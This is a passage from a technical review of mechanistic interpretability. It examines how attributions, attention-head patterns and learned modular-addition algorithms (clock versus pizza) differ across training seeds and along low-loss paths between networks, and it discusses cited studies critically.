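Averaging over networks is the most direct response to these disagreements. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the ensemble, so it describes a bank's model only if the bank makes its decisions with the ensemble rather than a single network. Averaging can also conceal the disagreement. If one network relies only on income and another only on debt, the average gives both equal weight, though neither network does. On some datasets, agreement also improves slowly as networks are added. Even with the combined method, ensembles of four networks matched on only 17% of signed lists for German Credit.

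More training data can also make explanations more similar. In *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023), explanations from good models of different types agreed more as the number of examples rose, and varied widely with fewer than 128. None of these models were neural networks. More data of the same kind would not make explanations agree if two features always had the same value as each other.

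Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an averaged attribution together with its standard deviation across networks, or with the share of networks that place each feature in their top k, and flagging cases with strong disagreement as uncertain. The measured spread depends on what varies between the runs. Their results imply that changing only the data order would often make explanations look more stable than they are. Including networks from along a path can widen the spread, because good networks there may have attribution scores outside the range found at the trained ends.

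A more ambitious response is to constrain training so that fewer explanations are possible. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model from the company Guide Labs. Before the final layer, the model passes its internal state through a module trained on labels from a library of over 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions, and users can raise or lower a concept to change the output. The company says that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale, and that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

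An exact explanation of one network can still differ from an exact explanation of another. If two concepts always occur together, the labels determine what each concept means but not how much the prediction relies on it. As in the earlier network a·x1 + b·x2, only the sum a + b affects the prediction, so networks trained from different seeds could split the credit differently. Measures such as the concept accuracy of Madsen and colleagues' model describe one network at a time, so they would not detect this difference.

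Weight decay would make the two weights equal in this simple case, because when a + b = 1, the penalty a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1/2. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout because these methods might reduce the variety of explanations, so their figures may overstate how much explanations disagree in ordinary practice. But Apicella and colleagues used both, and their networks still relied on different features.

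## How attention patterns differ between seeds and along a path

A transformer computes its attention patterns in every forward pass, so researchers can record them directly, whereas they have to estimate attributions. Comparing the patterns of two networks is harder because the order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one network may have the same function as head 7 in another, so researchers have to match the heads before they can measure how much the patterns differ.

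### Matching heads and measuring the distance

The other ways to change a head's weights without changing its output don't complicate the comparison of attention patterns, because inserting a matrix and its inverse between queries and keys, or between values and output, leaves the pattern unchanged. If two networks split text into the same tokens, their patterns for a given text are tables of the same shape.

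Suppose networks A and B each have two heads in a layer, with these average similarities between their patterns:

| | B's head 1 | B's head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's head 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's head 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we match each head in A to the most similar head in B, both match B's head 1, and the average similarity is 0.85. Matching each head in B to the most similar head in A instead gives similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. A one-to-one matching, which uses each head only once, also averages 0.6. It is a stricter test than the best-match score, because it shows whether the two layers contain the same set of heads rather than only whether B has a head like a given head of A.

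Both methods look for similar pairs, so they find some similarity even between unrelated networks, and a best match tends to score higher when there are more heads to choose from. Matching the heads on one set of texts and measuring the distance on another reduces this bias.

A common measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of attention weights p and q with their average m = (p + q)/2:

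JS(p, q) = ½·Σ pj·ln(pj/mj) + ½·Σ qj·ln(qj/mj)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two lists of attention weights is 0 when the lists are equal and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when they give weight to entirely different positions. To compare two heads, one averages the divergence over query positions and texts.

### Attention that moves without changing the output

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, with weights (0.9, 0.1) in one network and (0.1, 0.9) in another. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each of the two sums in the formula is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2 = 0.37. The divergence is therefore 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum.

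In this example, one head gives two positions attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If both positions carry the same value vector v, the first head outputs 0.9v + 0.1v = v and the second outputs 0.1v + 0.9v = v. Gradually lowering the difference between the positions' scores from 2.2 to −2.2 moves the first pattern to the second through (0.5, 0.5). The output stays at v throughout, so the loss doesn't change. But if the values are 1 and 0, the same shift in attention moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1.

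In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied trained text models with an attention layer. For each text, they kept the other weights fixed and searched for a very different attention pattern that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found one. The original attention weights also correlated only weakly with gradient-based attributions. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not show why a model made its prediction.

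Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention separately for each text, so no single trained model produced all the altered patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. Even where this succeeded, the resulting patterns worked less well than the originals when used as fixed weights in a simpler model. They also trained models normally from several seeds to see how much attention varies when only the seed changes.

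The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The altered patterns are good evidence that the same prediction can come from different attention patterns, and the reply doesn't refute this. Whether the original pattern describes what the trained model does is a separate question, and answering it requires interventions on that model. Networks from other seeds are a fairer comparison than patterns altered text by text, because each network is a complete model produced by ordinary training.

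The equal-values example concerns a single input, and attention patterns can vary much less if the layer's output must stay the same on every input. The proof by Tran and colleagues for rotary encodings implies that, apart from exceptional weights, two attention layers whose matched patterns differ give different outputs for some input. The full networks can still behave alike, because that input may never occur in real text and later layers may compensate for the difference.

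### Head stability across 50 seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well attention heads recur across seeds in GPT-style language models. They used models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without feed-forward layers. They trained each design from 50 seeds on two billion tokens of web text, and GPT-2-small (12 layers of 12 heads, 124 million weights) from five seeds on nine billion tokens. They ran all of this training once with Adam and once with AdamW, for a total of 26 set-ups and 1,210 networks.

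They ran 100 short prompts through each network. For each head in one network, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention table and that of every head in the same layer of another network. They averaged each pair's similarity over the prompts and kept the highest average as the head's best match. The head's stability is the mean of these best-match values over all the other seeds. Several heads can have the same best match, as in the example with the average of 0.85.

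In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network in the 8- and 12-layer models. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When heads could be matched across layers, most still matched best with a head in the same layer, but the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer.

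The similarity measure may cause part of the dip. Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. If all heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a close match in any other seed, even if the two heads do different jobs. A fairer measure would subtract the similarity expected between unrelated heads at that depth.

The effect of prompt length has a similar problem. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But in these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first row of every attention table is the same, and the next few rows leave little room for difference. If one head always attends to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, the cosine similarity between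 their tables is √(Hn/n), where n is the number of tokens and Hn = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The similarity falls from 0.68 at 5 tokens to 0.30 at 50, although neither head's rule changes.

Training with AdamW, which adds a form of weight decay to Adam, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them. It helped the shallower models with feed-forward layers only slightly. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. Since AdamW is standard for language models, the results with plain Adam probably overstate the instability of models trained in practice.

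Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by limiting how much the weights grow. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.84 in the 8-layer models. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for 2-layer models are uninformative, because two points always lie on a line. Query weight size is also an odd measure on its own, because doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Weight decay could also raise the similarity score just by shrinking queries and keys, which flattens attention and makes unrelated heads look more alike.

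The residual stream seemed more stable between seeds than the heads. Bali and colleagues compared it using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both networks. Rotating one network's activations doesn't change the score. But CKA is on a different scale from the cosine similarity between attention tables, so a higher number for the residual stream only suggests that it is more stable.

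To test whether the unstable heads matter, the group set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, zeroing an unstable head tended to hurt prediction more than zeroing a stable one. The correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in one layer.

Removing one head without changing the others is also only one way to measure importance. According to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), earlier experiments of this kind mostly found no strong link between how interpretable a head is and how important it is. The paper contrasts them with an experiment that trained all the heads together while penalising their number. Most of the heads that remained had recognisable roles, such as tracking position or syntax. A head's measured importance can therefore depend on which test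 is used.

### The same time but a different layer

Another approach is to choose a simple behaviour and look for it in every seed, since a cosine between whole tables doesn't show what a head does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this for heads that attend to the previous token. He lists five ways components of two networks could correspond: their function, their position, when they develop, how they interact with other components, and their region of weight space. His experiment covers position and development.

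Trott studied Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using nine seeds of each size. He scored each attention head by the average attention from each token to the one before it, in sentences from ten English stories. In all 36 networks, the highest-scoring head emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation in that head's score over training. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

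The location of the strongest heads varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to be in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their location showed little agreement between models of different sizes.

Trott measured 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000. This documents the early rise well, but differences in later timing could easily go unnoticed. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so his correlation of 0.99 between the seeds' training curves is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

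Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attends from "lamb" to the word before it, and how well the distance between the model's two representations of "lamb" predicts people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

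Rivière and Trott made attention uniform in two layer 3 heads of the main release of Pythia-14M by setting their query and key matrices to zero. This reduced the share of variation in the ratings that the model could explain. Relative to the intact model, the drop was about 21 percentage points greater than when they did the same to other heads in that layer. Changing such heads had a far smaller effect in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads and may have others with a similar function.

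Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This closely matches the result for previous-token heads, and it may be largely the same result. The clarifying word comes directly before the ambiguous one in all the test sentences, so any previous-token head would score highly. When Rivière and Trott inserted "sort of" between the two words in the main model, the head that had attended most strongly to the clarifying word switched to "of", while the other head still attended to the clarifying word. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test in the other seeds, or test the effect of removing heads there. The attention behaviour therefore recurs across seeds, but the heads may not do the same job in each network.

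### Chance in when a pattern is learned

Other attention patterns appear at very different times across seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply. All ten seeds solved this by the end of training at the two largest sizes, but some seeds at smaller sizes never did. Successful seeds solved it at widely varying times, although larger models were faster on average.

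To find out what changes when a model starts to succeed, the group compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced the attention patterns of some heads in the earlier model with those from the later one. This change alone recovered most of the improvement. The effect came from several heads together, including one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the number to copy.

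This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns held the earlier model back, since its other weights could already use them. But the group chose the 16 heads with the largest individual effects on the same prompt they used to test them together, so the measured recovery is probably too large. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run also have very similar weights. Patterns from another seed might not work nearly as well, because its heads would feed different information into the rest of the network.

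Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random lists of 16 bits, using a task whose correct attention pattern is known. Each of the 16 output bits depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even, so the model has to learn which three bits to attend to for each output. It learned these in sudden jumps, and the order and timing differed between seeds. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits, training became smooth and almost immediate.

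The results fit Trott's if a simple pattern that helps with nearly all text appears at a predictable time, while rarer combinations depend more on chance. The two studies also measure different things. Trott averages attention over ordinary sentences, whereas Baherwani and colleagues record when the correct answer to a single prompt becomes the model's top prediction. A small difference between seeds can shift that moment considerably.

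Two networks with similar average loss can differ in whether they have learned a pattern. A rarely needed skill has little effect on average loss, so a low-loss path can connect a network that has the skill to one that lacks it.

### What to expect along a low-loss path

No published study appears to have followed attention patterns along a low-loss path between independently trained networks. The closest work comes from the Low-Loss Path Finding group. Papers by Tian et al. and Yao et al., including Tian et al.'s October 2026 work on modular addition, describe paths mainly by loss, performance and distances between weights.

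The modular-addition path would suit such a study well because it moves attention in small, separate stages. The algorithm goes through the two blocks in order, taking the four heads in each block one at a time. Within each head, it moves the queries, then the keys, then the values. Each stage lasts 400 rounds.

An attention pattern depends continuously on the weights, so it can't jump from network A's pattern to network B's, but it can differ from both along the path. Once a head's queries have moved and its keys have not, the head combines B's queries with keys that originally matched A's queries. The two networks can use unrelated coordinates for queries and keys, so the resulting pattern may resemble neither network's unless the repairs adapt the keys in time. The head's pattern should therefore differ most from both networks' patterns between its query and key stages.

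Individual heads should also change roles along a path. Suppose A and B have the same four kinds of head in each layer, in random order. The chance that all four are in the same places in both networks is 1/24 for one layer and 1/576 for two. Almost every path to the unaltered B would then have to change what individual heads do, even though both networks contain the same set. On the path that swaps two units with the help of a third, two units temporarily have the same role. If heads change places in a similar way, two heads in a layer should show nearly the same pattern for part of the path. Along that part, a best-match score could stay high while a one-to-one score falls.

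In deeper language models, attention patterns differ more between seeds in the middle layers, which suggests that they would also change most there along a path. This does not establish that they would, because the seed comparisons cover only the ends of a path, and the dip in similarity in the middle layers may partly come from the similarity measure.

A direct test would take perhaps 50 networks along each of several paths and run the same inputs through all of them. At each point it would measure three things:

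1. The divergence between each head's current pattern and its pattern in A, which needs no matching.
2. The divergence from A and from B after one-to-one matching, which separates a change of place from a change in the set of patterns.
3. The rise in loss when A's pattern replaces the current one in a single head.

The third measurement distinguishes a harmless change, like the one in the equal-values example, from a change that the rest of the network depends on. As with attributions, results from the second measurement can be compared with the typical difference between seeds. A path that only rotates a head's queries and keys together is a useful control, because the attention pattern should not change at all along it.

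Low-Loss Path Finding produces a complete network at every step, so these measurements need no further training. The modular addition setup has only eight heads and 9,409 possible questions, so one could compute every average exactly, without sampling.

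## Which algorithm small networks learn under different seeds

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what the whole network computes. For a few small tasks, researchers can read the complete algorithm from a trained network's weights. The most studied of these is modular addition, in which the network takes inputs a and b and computes the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The grokking experiments used p = 97, but here p is general. On a clock face, p is 12, and 8 + 6 = 2 because 14 leaves a remainder of 2.

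### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that transformers learn for this task. Both place each number a from 0 to p − 1 on a circle at the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/p and f is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and f = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. Trained networks usually combine several circles with different frequencies.

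The clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds the two angles. This involves multiplication, since cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka·cos kb − sin ka·sin kb, and attention can do the multiplying. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct.

The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre. Doubling its angle gives k(a + b), and the score is

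|cos(k(a − b)/2)|·cos(k(a + b − c))

For example, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°. Their midpoint is at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, where 2 is. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The table gives the scores for p = 12 and k = 2π/12.

| Sum | Pizza factor | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
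|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 7 + 2 = 9 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm therefore needs other frequencies for 9 + 3, but applying the same formula to them isn't enough when p = 12. At any odd frequency, 9 and 3 are still opposite each other, so the factor is 0. At any even frequency, the answers 0 and 6 fall on the same point, so they get the same score.

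A circle with twice the original frequency helps if the network uses its midpoint without doubling the angle and reverses the sign. The extra score is −cos(k(a − b))·cos(k(a + b − c)). For 9 + 3, this is highest at c = 0. Zhong and colleagues found such helper circles in a trained network and called them "accompanying pizzas".

The pizza doesn't have to multiply its inputs. The function |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two relu units can compute an absolute value. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks double the angle. Each hidden unit has its own phase φ. It responds to the midpoint's angle shifted by φ, and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). With many units at evenly spread phases, the sum approximates an integral, apart from the factor for the midpoint's distance:

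∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

In the network studied most closely, the output phases were almost exactly twice the input phases. The general result also held in another 150 transformers.

### Width and attention strength

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with p = 59. One with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. Another with constant attention, which adds up the information from both positions with fixed weights, learned the pizza algorithm.

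They then restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The squared correlation between the two formulas is about 8/π², or 0.81, so the clock formula would fit fairly well even if the network followed the pizza formula exactly. The 75% figure therefore does not mean that the network was partly a clock.

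A measure called distance irrelevance separates the two better. It is the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm.

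They also compared how the output responds to changes in each input's embedding. In the constant-attention network, the two responses were almost identical, as expected for the pizza algorithm. But that network's hidden layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, so this symmetry is almost inevitable. The design also makes the pizza algorithm's factor hard to avoid, since any sum of two points on a circle contains it.

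To study the cases in between, the group mixed the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the ordinary attention pattern, J gives every position the same weight, and α is the attention rate. At width 128, networks shifted from the pizza to the clock as α rose. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does, because attention still assigns only one number to each position.

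The boundary between the two algorithms was clear across many separate training runs. This suggests that, except near the boundary, the architecture affects which algorithm a network learns more than the seed does.

That conclusion covers only networks whose number embeddings form circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues in describing circular structure as a robust regularity, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. However, the test for circles is strict. It requires each of the four largest principal components of the embeddings to be almost a pure wave, but these components can mix two circles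 of equal size, so some networks that failed the test may still have used circles.

Distance irrelevance can also mislead. Yip and colleagues found that helper circles at twice the main frequencies make a pizza network's scores look more like a clock's. For instance, if a helper circle has half the weight of the main one, the combined factor is

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| − ½·cos(k(a − b))

which stays between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas the pizza's own factor runs from 0 to 1. The score then depends much less on a − b, although the network still works with midpoints.

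Networks without attention don't always learn the pizza algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained relu networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on sums modulo 31. They varied the optimiser and how each unit's learning signal was computed. Every combination that generalised after a delay learned the same wave-based algorithm, and none learned the pizza algorithm. These networks have separate weights for a and b, so the first layer isn't limited to the sum of two points, which may explain the difference.

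The number of units that carried out the algorithm varied much more between training methods. If aj is the size of unit j's outgoing weights, the effective number of units is (Σ aj)²/Σ aj². In the first hidden layer, this was about 154 with ordinary Adam and 254 when every unit received a learning signal of equal size, with little variation between seeds. The share of units in use, measured by how much removing each unit changed the right answer's score, rose from 42% to 80%. Researchers who list the important units could therefore find very different circuits in networks that use the same algorithm.

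### A common algorithm built from approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza both implement the same, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers without common factors. For p = 12, the sum 8 + 6 has remainder 2 modulo 3 and remainder 2 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so 2 is the sum modulo 12. Numbers that share a remainder, such as 2, 5, 8 and 11 modulo 3, form a coset.

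A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split in this way, but a unit with a single frequency groups numbers similarly. At frequency 10, adding 6 to a number moves it 60/59 of the way round the circle, which is one full turn plus about 6°. So the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 are close together on the circle, and a unit that responds strongly to one also responds strongly to the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency favours answers in one approximate coset, and adding several frequencies together singles out the answer that belongs to all of their cosets.

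They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. If a network uses m random frequencies, the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ))/(ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, five frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of more than 0.5 with probability at least 90%. With five frequencies, the right answer's score is 5.

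The group trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks with one to four layers, including the two architectures of Zhong and colleagues. They varied the seeds and hyperparameters and used both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, simple waves in a and b described the units well, and replacing the units with the fitted waves usually preserved the network's accuracy. Describing the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. In the one-layer clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. When p was 66, which has exact cosets, networks of every type tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

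These results are strong evidence that the networks build their answers from a few frequencies, but weaker evidence that they share a single algorithm, because the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. Any run of neighbours on the circle counts, whatever its length, so any unit that responds to an arc of one circle fits the definition. The theorem also assumes that the score is a sum of terms cos(k(a + b − c)), as in the clock. This sum omits the extra factor in the pizza's score, so the guaranteed lead doesn't apply to pizza networks as the theorem is stated.

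McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits can be very different. They compare this to implementing a search algorithm with either a queue or a linked list. The difference between the clock and the pizza still matters for predicting what happens when someone alters the network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences a − b, while the clock's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The common algorithm alone isn't enough to predict which will happen, so it is a coarser description of the two networks and doesn't show that they work in the same way.

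*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the link between them in more detail. A network can keep the angles of a and b separate, which gives a torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. The pizza's midpoints fill a disc, which is a linear projection of that torus. This projection loses information. With p = 12 and f = 1, for example, the pairs (9, 3) and (0, 6) are different points on the torus, but both land at the centre of the disc. The shape depends on the phases that first-layer units use for the two inputs. If every unit uses the same phase for both, the layer's output depends only on the sum of the points for a and b.

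### Small subspaces shared between seeds

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compares networks through small subspaces of their activations. An algorithmic core is a set of directions in a layer that is sufficient to perform the task and whose removal reduces performance to near chance. Schiffman finds a core by collecting the layer's activations in a matrix H and the sensitivities of the outputs to those activations in a matrix J. The leading singular directions of H·Jᵀ are those along which the activations vary and the outputs respond. Schiffman then tests the core by keeping only these directions, and separately by removing them.

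In one experiment, three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds learned to predict a random sequence with four states, where each state depends only on the one before. Each network had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional hidden state. The cores were at angles of 75° to 90° to one another, but after suitable linear transformations their contents had correlations of about 0.99. The way each core changed from one step to the next also matched the rules that generated the sequence.

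The task itself could produce most of this agreement. If the core records only the current state, it has four possible values, and four points in general position span three dimensions. A linear transformation and a shift can turn any such set into any other. Fitting the average change from one step to the next would then recover the rules of the sequence automatically. So the experiment shows that the networks store the same information in different directions, but it gives little evidence about whether they compute it in the same way.

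Modular addition allowed more variety. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with p = 53 and fitted a linear operator describing how the core changes when the sum rises by 1. In all three, the operator became a set of rotations at about the time the network began to generalise, but the frequencies of the rotations differed between seeds. We can't tell from the rotations whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. If the core represents only the sum, adding 1 fifty-three times returns it to its starting point, so any exact linear operator has to be cyclic, whichever algorithm the network uses.

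With further training under weight decay, the core also grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and came to use nearly all 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the network had generalised, the core stayed compact. Weight decay favours spreading a contribution over many frequencies, just as it favours equal weights in the earlier network a·x1 + b·x2. If all runs eventually use nearly every frequency, longer training should make networks trained from different seeds more alike. A difference in frequencies between two networks could therefore depend partly on when their training stopped.

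### How many explanations fit one network

Comparing explanations between seeds assumes that each network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only explanation of a given behaviour that meets the chosen criteria.

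Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The researchers used two approaches to investigate which logic gates the hidden units implement.

A search that started from circuits found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. An interpretation of one of these circuits labels each unit's activations as 0 or 1 so that the units behave as logic gates. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

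The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 valid ways to assign their steps to groups of units.

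Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

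The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, so many labellings can fit. Two circuits also count as different if they differ only by one unnecessary unit. But the two XOR algorithms do have different intermediate steps, and the tests gave no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues also found that selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

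Two researchers could therefore report different circuits even if they studied the same network. A fair comparison between seeds would first measure how much the explanation varies when one repeats the analysis on a single network. This is less of a problem for modular addition, because the clock and pizza algorithms lead to different predictions about scores and about the effect of isolating a circle.

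Méloux and colleagues also question whether explanations have to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well if someone only wants to predict or control a network. To find out what the network does internally, they suggest stricter tests, such as accounting for every internal state and justifying why an explanation leaves some components out.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithms

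In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose comparing sets of networks instead of single explanations. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all such networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample. It makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how the network does the task. It then measures the distance between two networks by how well a linear map can turn one's hidden activations into the other's and back. If each network's variants are always closer to it than the other network is, the score is 0. If distance doesn't distinguish the variants from the other network, the score is 1.

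Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and produced 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also partly reflects how different two algorithms are.

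The variants all came from hand-coded networks, so this test doesn't show how the method handles networks trained from different seeds. For trained networks, Congruity also depends on having found the right circuit, a step that Méloux and colleagues showed to be ambiguous. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that link similar activations to equivalent interpretations, but the bounds are loose when an interpretation's implementations vary widely.

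Two networks trained on modular addition might both use the clock, one with frequency 3 and the other with frequency 17. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all the inputs, so no linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Altering unused components wouldn't change the frequencies either, so the two clocks would probably count as different under Congruity. But for a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers turns one clock into the other, so whether they count as the same algorithm depends on whether the definition allows that relabelling.

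### A path from a clock to a pizza

No published study appears to have joined a clock network to a pizza network by a low-loss path and tracked the algorithm along it. Tian and colleagues have joined image classifiers trained with different hyperparameters. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, described earlier, found low-loss paths between modular-addition transformers with independent starting weights, so the same approach may work for clock and pizza networks.

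To look for a path between a pizza network and a clock network, both would need the same architecture. Setting all the queries in an ordinary transformer to zero makes its attention constant, so one can rewrite a constant-attention pizza network as an ordinary transformer, with its values rescaled, and look for a path from there to a clock network.

If the network has enough spare units to hold both circuits, a path should exist. The clock can fade out while the pizza fades in. With the pizza's share at s, the score for one frequency is

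[1 − s + s·|cos(k(a − b)/2)|]·cos(k(a + b − c))

The factor in brackets is positive whenever s is below 1, so the right answer has the highest score for every pair. Halfway along the path, with p = 12, the factor is 0.93 for 8 + 6 and 0.5 for 9 + 3. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Such a path would connect the two networks without making their algorithms more alike.

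To learn how the algorithm changes along a path found by training, researchers could isolate each circle at many points and check whether accuracy depends on a − b. If the circles switch one at a time, the networks in between are hybrids, with some frequencies working as clocks and others as pizzas. Zhong and colleagues suspect that such hybrids exist. If all the circles change together, the algorithms blend within each frequency, and the cut-off between clock and pizza is arbitrary. If neither formula fits in the middle, the path passes through a different algorithm, perhaps one that doesn't use circles at all. Comparing which input changes leave performance intact would miss these differences, since networks with all three kinds of algorithm can answer every sum correctly.

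Failure to find a path would be harder to interpret, because the search method could be at fault. Searching for paths between two clocks with different frequencies would help test this. If the search easily found those paths but consistently failed to find paths from clocks to pizzas at the same width and loss threshold, that would be evidence that the two algorithms occupy separate low-loss regions. If both kinds of path were equally easy to find, switching algorithms would be no harder than switching frequencies.

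## Whether language models share features and circuits across seeds

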